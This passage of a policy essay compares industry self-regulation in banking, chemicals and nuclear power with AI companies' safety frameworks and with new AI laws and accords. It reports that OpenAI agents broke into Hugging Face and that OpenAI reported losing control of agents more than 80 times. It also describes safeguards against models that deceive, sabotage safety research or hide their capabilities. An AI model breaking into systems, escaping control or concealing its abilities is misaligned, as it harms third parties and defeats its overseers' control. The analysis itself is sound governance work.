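None of these studies could assign companies to strict or lax programmes at random. Strict programmes may attract companies that would pass an inspection anyway, so self-selection could again explain some of the advantage. Certification has a more mixed record elsewhere. Resources for the Future's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* reviewed 37 studies of schemes that certify goods as sustainably produced. Only 14 used credible methods, and only six of those found any benefit.

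King and Lenox think that programme members also need to face penalties, and that "informed outsiders" should impose them. Their main example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to inspect its own plants. The Institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A trade association has trouble creating such penalties by itself, partly because competition law often stops rivals from punishing each other.

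The evidence for the nuclear example comes from Joseph Rees's detailed history of the industry, and there is no comparison group. King and Lenox mention that the small number of companies and the limited competition between them may also have helped.

Many researchers add a third condition, that companies expect the government to step in if self-regulation fails. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use either this threat or pressure from campaign groups to discipline their members. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, reaches a similar view. It adds that the effects studies do find are generally small, so these programmes can at best modestly supplement regulation.

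Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. But they were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promise.

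So a regulator may get more out of self-regulation by inspecting every company regularly than by threatening a particular company into promising something. Facilities that receive explicit threats may have been worse to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

These conditions aren't always enough. The banks had a binding law, an experienced supervisor and an outside check before they could use a model, and they still understated their risk. The factories under state planning laws made progress with weaker checks, perhaps because they could save money by finding waste, whereas the banks had a financial reason not to find risk.

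### How much of this applies to AI

AI companies have the same incentive that misled the banks. Karnofsky describes pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models were below the capability thresholds, as the banking evidence would lead us to expect. Having an outside expert approve a company's test methods in advance might not solve the problem, because the company could still choose the most convenient of several defensible methods.

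However, the methods that exposed the problem in banking don't carry over to AI. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could show the models' faults because banks record which borrowers default, and after a few years there were enough loans to compare the predictions with the results. A prediction that an AI model adds little to the risk of an epidemic may never be tested this way. The interest rates banks charged also made it possible to compare their private risk estimates with their public ones. Making that comparison for an AI company would require access to its internal documents.

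Regular measurement also made the pollution studies possible. Factories have to report on the same list of chemicals every year, in pounds. King and Lenox noted that the industry they studied was one of the most closely measured, in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that such a study would be "almost impossible" in many other industries. AI companies choose their own tests and change them as models improve, so even one company's results may not be comparable from one year to the next.

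Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm usually adopts a self-regulatory programme at about the same time, which leaves no firms outside the programme to compare them with. The leading AI developers also adopted their safety frameworks at about the same time.

Self-selection could make AI companies' safety frameworks look better than they are, if careful companies are the ones that write them, but it could also make them look worse. In the chemical industry, the large, well-known and relatively dirty companies were the most likely to join the voluntary programme, because they had the most to lose from public anger. The AI companies with the most capable models are also the most exposed to criticism. If they have both the strongest frameworks and the most serious incidents, that doesn't show that the frameworks failed.

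The studies above also don't show whether self-regulation prevents disasters. The industry created Responsible Care because of Bhopal, but the studies measured routine pollution. King and Lenox explain that accidents are too rare to reveal much about how well a firm is doing. A company could release more solvent every year and still have become better at preventing explosions. The narrower finding that carries over to AI companies is that, when nobody checked compliance and no company lost its membership, companies that had signed a code of more than 100 practices did no better than companies that hadn't, on an outcome the code was supposed to improve.

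Requirements like the state planning laws would probably work better for some AI safeguards than for others. A company that examines how it protects its model weights may find weaknesses that threaten its own trade secrets, and one that studies how its agents misbehave may end up with a better product, so both have reason to act on what they learn. Filters against biological misuse use computing power and annoy legitimate users, and most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, so a duty to write a plan gives a company much less reason to improve them.

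Because there are few AI companies, outsiders can read every framework and study every major incident. The nuclear industry succeeded partly for the same reason. But nuclear operators faced limited competition, so a cautious operator didn't have to fear losing customers to a reckless one, and they all had a regulator that could close a plant. AI companies compete hard, and governments have only recently begun to make them follow their own frameworks.

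Responsible Care also shows the risk of treating membership as a sign of safety. If customers and officials ask only whether an AI company has a framework, a company with a weak one gets as much credit as a company with a strong one. Published comparisons of the frameworks' contents make it harder for a weak framework to get that credit. They have less effect on a company that doesn't mind a bad grade, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that the companies with the worst records are the least likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves.

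## What happens when governments build on frameworks that companies write?

A government that builds on company-written frameworks makes some promises enforceable, but the company still decides much of what it can be punished for. California fines companies that break their own frameworks, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. European law reduces this problem by requiring companies to limit severe risks whatever their frameworks promise. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors but has no penalty for a company that ignores them.

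### What governments fix and what they leave open

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same companies as in California | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed it |
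| What they must write | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office | A public framework, a public report with each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | A public framework | A process for internal controls, which they agreed to announce |
| Who checks | The AI Office, and in most cases outside evaluators | The state's Attorney General | A new state office, and the Attorney General | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board |
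| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Dates | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| What the company decides | Its thresholds and methods, which the AI Office can reject | Its thresholds, safeguards and how firmly it commits to them | Much the same as in California | Its controls, its auditor and what to publish |

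The European Union gives companies the least discretion. The AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, test their models, report serious incidents and protect models from theft. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

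The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies still set their own thresholds and say how much risk they will accept. But if the AI Office finds those choices inadequate, it can demand changes and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw a model. The Code also requires outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office has been able to impose fines for only four months, so there is little evidence of how strict it will be.

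California's law is closer to a pure management-based rule. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Attorney General enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law lists the subjects a company's framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and security for model weights. It doesn't require an outside audit, and no official has to approve the framework before the company uses it.

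Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also required companies to report some kinds of incidents only if they cause actual harm, and let companies withhold their assessments of internally used models from the public and give a summary only to the state.

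New York's law closely follows California's. One difference is that New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

### The incentive to promise less

Two invented companies show how SB 53 works. Linden writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Sorrel writes that it may use outside laboratories where appropriate. Each then releases a model without an outside test because the laboratory is busy for a month.

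California can fine Linden for breaking its framework. Sorrel did the same thing, but the wording of its own framework didn't forbid it. When Linden next revises its framework, its lawyers will probably suggest Sorrel's wording. If Linden accepts, the law will have led Linden to drop a promise that it might usually have kept.

A law with a fixed duty doesn't have this effect. If the state required both companies to get an outside test, neither could avoid a fine by changing its framework. The EU's general duty to reduce severe risks works partly this way. A company can't escape it by promising little, but it can still argue about how much risk reduction is enough.

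#### How large the fine is

Suppose Linden expects its new model to bring in $100 million a month, or about $139,000 an hour. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would equal about seven hours of the model's sales.

| Maximum fine | Equivalent delay in the launch |
|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | About 7 hours |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | About 22 hours |
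| California's bill before the cut: $10 million | 3 days |
| EU, 3% of $20 billion: $600 million | 6 months |

In California, Linden wouldn't wait a month for the laboratory if it cared only about fines and sales, but in Europe it might well wait. The real difference is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because sales aren't profit. If running the model costs 60% of what it earns, the Californian fine equals about 18 hours of profit, rather than seven hours of sales. Some customers would also buy a month later.

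A single release might also involve several violations, but the state has to discover and prove them. If Linden thinks the state has a one in four chance of doing that for any one violation, its expected fine for that violation is $250,000, or less than two hours of sales.

The small fine also gives a company little reason to promise less if it can cover the fine with a morning's sales. An official finding that the company broke its safety promises could do much more damage, by upsetting customers and investors and helping people who want to sue. Companies that care about their reputations therefore have the strongest legal reason to promise less.

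#### What pushes the other way

Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to promise more. Anyone can compare Linden's framework with Sorrel's, and a business customer or prospective employee may prefer the firmer one. SB 53 helps by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind would now have to explain changes like those they made in 2025. A bad reason would satisfy the law, but others could at least criticise it.

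Requiring minimum content also helps, because Sorrel has to address every subject the law lists. For example, it has to write something about outside assessors, even if only that it seldom uses them. But the requirement does little to prevent vague statements.

Litigation is the least predictable of these pressures. After an accident, a court might hold it against a company that its framework lacked detail. But lawyers can also use a detailed public promise as evidence that the company misled people, so the threat of a lawsuit could make companies act more carefully, or only word their frameworks more carefully.

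### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that it would comply with the law through a new Frontier Compliance Framework. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflect what the company considers best practice. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to cover the legal requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

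Anthropic can therefore break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without violating its framework under SB 53, unless both contain that promise. The law's ban on materially misleading statements still applies, but proving that a company misled people is harder than showing that it skipped a promised test.

If SB 53 encouraged companies to promise less, we would expect to see roughly this, because a company would put the minimum in the document that can lead to a fine and state its ambitions elsewhere. But the companies also have ordinary reasons for separate documents. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers much larger harms. The legal duties also depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it wants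 to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and will address other legal requirements in separate documents.

OpenAI's two documents give some support to both explanations. They define dangerous capabilities in very similar ways. For example, the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk in the legal framework uses nearly the same words as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The documents differ more in what they require. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards while OpenAI is still developing a Critical model. The only thing the legal framework's passage on safeguards firmly rules out is deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI also writes that the processes in the legal framework apply to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

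However, the legal framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a main category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says most of its tiers for loss of control may change substantially. Still, the law seems to have made OpenAI write more fully about both dangers than it did in its own policy.

The separation also makes it less likely that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause to avoid fines under SB 53. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but by then it had already moved its legal promises to the other document. Its stated worry about falling behind careless rivals explains the timing better.

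A split like this between enforceable and voluntary commitments may be useful, because companies would have more reason to stop making ambitious promises if every one could lead to a fine. But the promises people quote when they praise a company's safety policy may not be the ones a state can enforce. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to list the commitments that appear only in their voluntary policies.

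### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The earliest prominent test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and The Midas Project complained that the release broke OpenAI's framework and therefore the law. OpenAI hadn't yet published its separate legal framework, so the argument was about the Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and argued that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

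OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and pointed out that it had clarified it in the model's system card. Its tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy.

The idea behind this answer is sensible, because a model that can hack but loses track of its task after ten minutes is less likely to carry out a secret plan than one that can work for days. But OpenAI published the clarification at the same time as the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the original text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

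OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it treated the model as if it had. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it concluded from substitute tests that the model lacked the ability and that the extra safeguards weren't needed. Both judgments may be reasonable if the evidence on autonomy was much clearer. But when a duty depends on two conditions, a company that is cautious about one can still avoid the duty by being confident that the other isn't met.

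The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint has become public, so it remains an allegation. The lack of a public finding is a problem for the law as well as for OpenAI. If the state published its reasons for accepting OpenAI's reading, other companies would learn how much discretion an ambiguous sentence gives them, and if it rejected the reading, they would learn that they have to resolve such doubts before a release.

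The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. The breach shows why the missing safeguards might matter, but it doesn't settle the February complaint, which was about a different release.

In September, The Midas Project made another complaint, this time about the new legal framework. According to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the group said OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, although the framework set up such tiers. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach, and said the legal framework explained how its practices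 fitted the regulations.

That defence is strongest for cybersecurity, where the two frameworks are similar and OpenAI published Astra's Critical classification. It is weaker for loss of control, because an assessment under the Preparedness Framework doesn't necessarily cover everything in that category. OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument with a short table in each system card giving the model's tier for each risk and explaining any gaps.

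### California used a different law

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither brought directly under SB 53. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other treats unsafe development and testing as a public nuisance, like a factory that endangers its neighbours.

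Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

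The choice of laws matters because a company doesn't write the standard for a public nuisance. If OpenAI's framework had promised nothing about testing, the state could still argue that the company's testing endangered people. But the claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI said, so the company would have fewer statements to defend if it had said less.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than the maximum under SB 53. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants court orders against the company. An order that stopped a type of testing for a month could cost OpenAI much more than either the fines sought here or the maximum fine under SB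 53.

Private parties are suing as well. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) mentions a class action alleging that the breach violated California's computer fraud law. A company deciding how carefully to test its models therefore has to consider lawsuits in addition to the fine for breaking its framework. But lawsuits are slow, and these began only after the models had broken into somebody's systems.

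### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of oversight for each company: internal controls, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is a voluntary commitment, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it.

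Wang and colleagues argue that a good commitment should be precise, suited to each company and open to public verification. These three tests give mixed results here.

The original text calls for "robust internal controls" over areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, without saying what would make a control robust. The administration improved on this on 3 December by adding deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. The deadlines don't specify what each body has to achieve.

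The accord fits some signatories better than others. It gives all six companies the same duties, including monitoring models during deployment. OpenAI can monitor models on its own servers, but Nvidia can't monitor its models once people have downloaded the weights. Each company can adapt by designing its own controls, but the accord doesn't specify what Nvidia should do instead of monitoring.

Public verification is the weakest part of the accord, which doesn't require companies to publish audit reports. In January, outsiders may be able to check whether a company has announced an auditor, but they won't necessarily learn what the auditor found. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

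#### For and against the flexible version

The accord's supporters think it can keep up with the technology. The Cato Institute, which favors light regulation, likes that companies can change their safeguards as models change, and that specialists will look for faults before anyone is hurt. It also likes that companies can choose auditors who don't have a government licence. Licensing could be slow, and it might exclude good testers in a field that has few of them. The National Law Review similarly argues that a duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

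Cato also thinks the accord may have some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might punish one that publicly promises an audit and then doesn't get one. That would work best for promises with dates. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". But Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

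Critics object that the companies choose and pay the people who check them. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no method of testing. A company can therefore ask several firms how they would examine its models and hire the one with the easiest tests, without asking anyone to lie. The German banks were similarly free to choose among defensible risk models, even though a supervisor had to approve the result.

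Even an honest audit may not tell the public whether a company's controls are adequate. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its filter to stop 60% of requests for help with a weapon, and the auditor finds that it stops 62%. The filter would pass, although it lets through more than a third of the dangerous requests. Someone would also have to assess whether 60% was a reasonable target.

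Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. The accord alone brings about none of these. But it could make a later law easier to write, since companies would already have auditors and board committees. Its text allows for such a law: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

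Such a law could keep much of the flexibility that supporters value. Companies could design their own controls while a regulator set minimum standards for auditors, or assigned them from an approved list, and required a public summary of each audit. Approving the list would bring back some of the licensing that Cato dislikes. But Cato also objects that the accord doesn't apply to new companies that never signed it, and a law would cover them. Cato further worries that the government could punish companies arbitrarily because the accord doesn't limit its powers, and a law could set those limits.

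The Dumfries House Principles, which several AI companies signed a few weeks before the accord's first deadline, are much less exact. They came out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control, but it is unclear whether they bind anyone.
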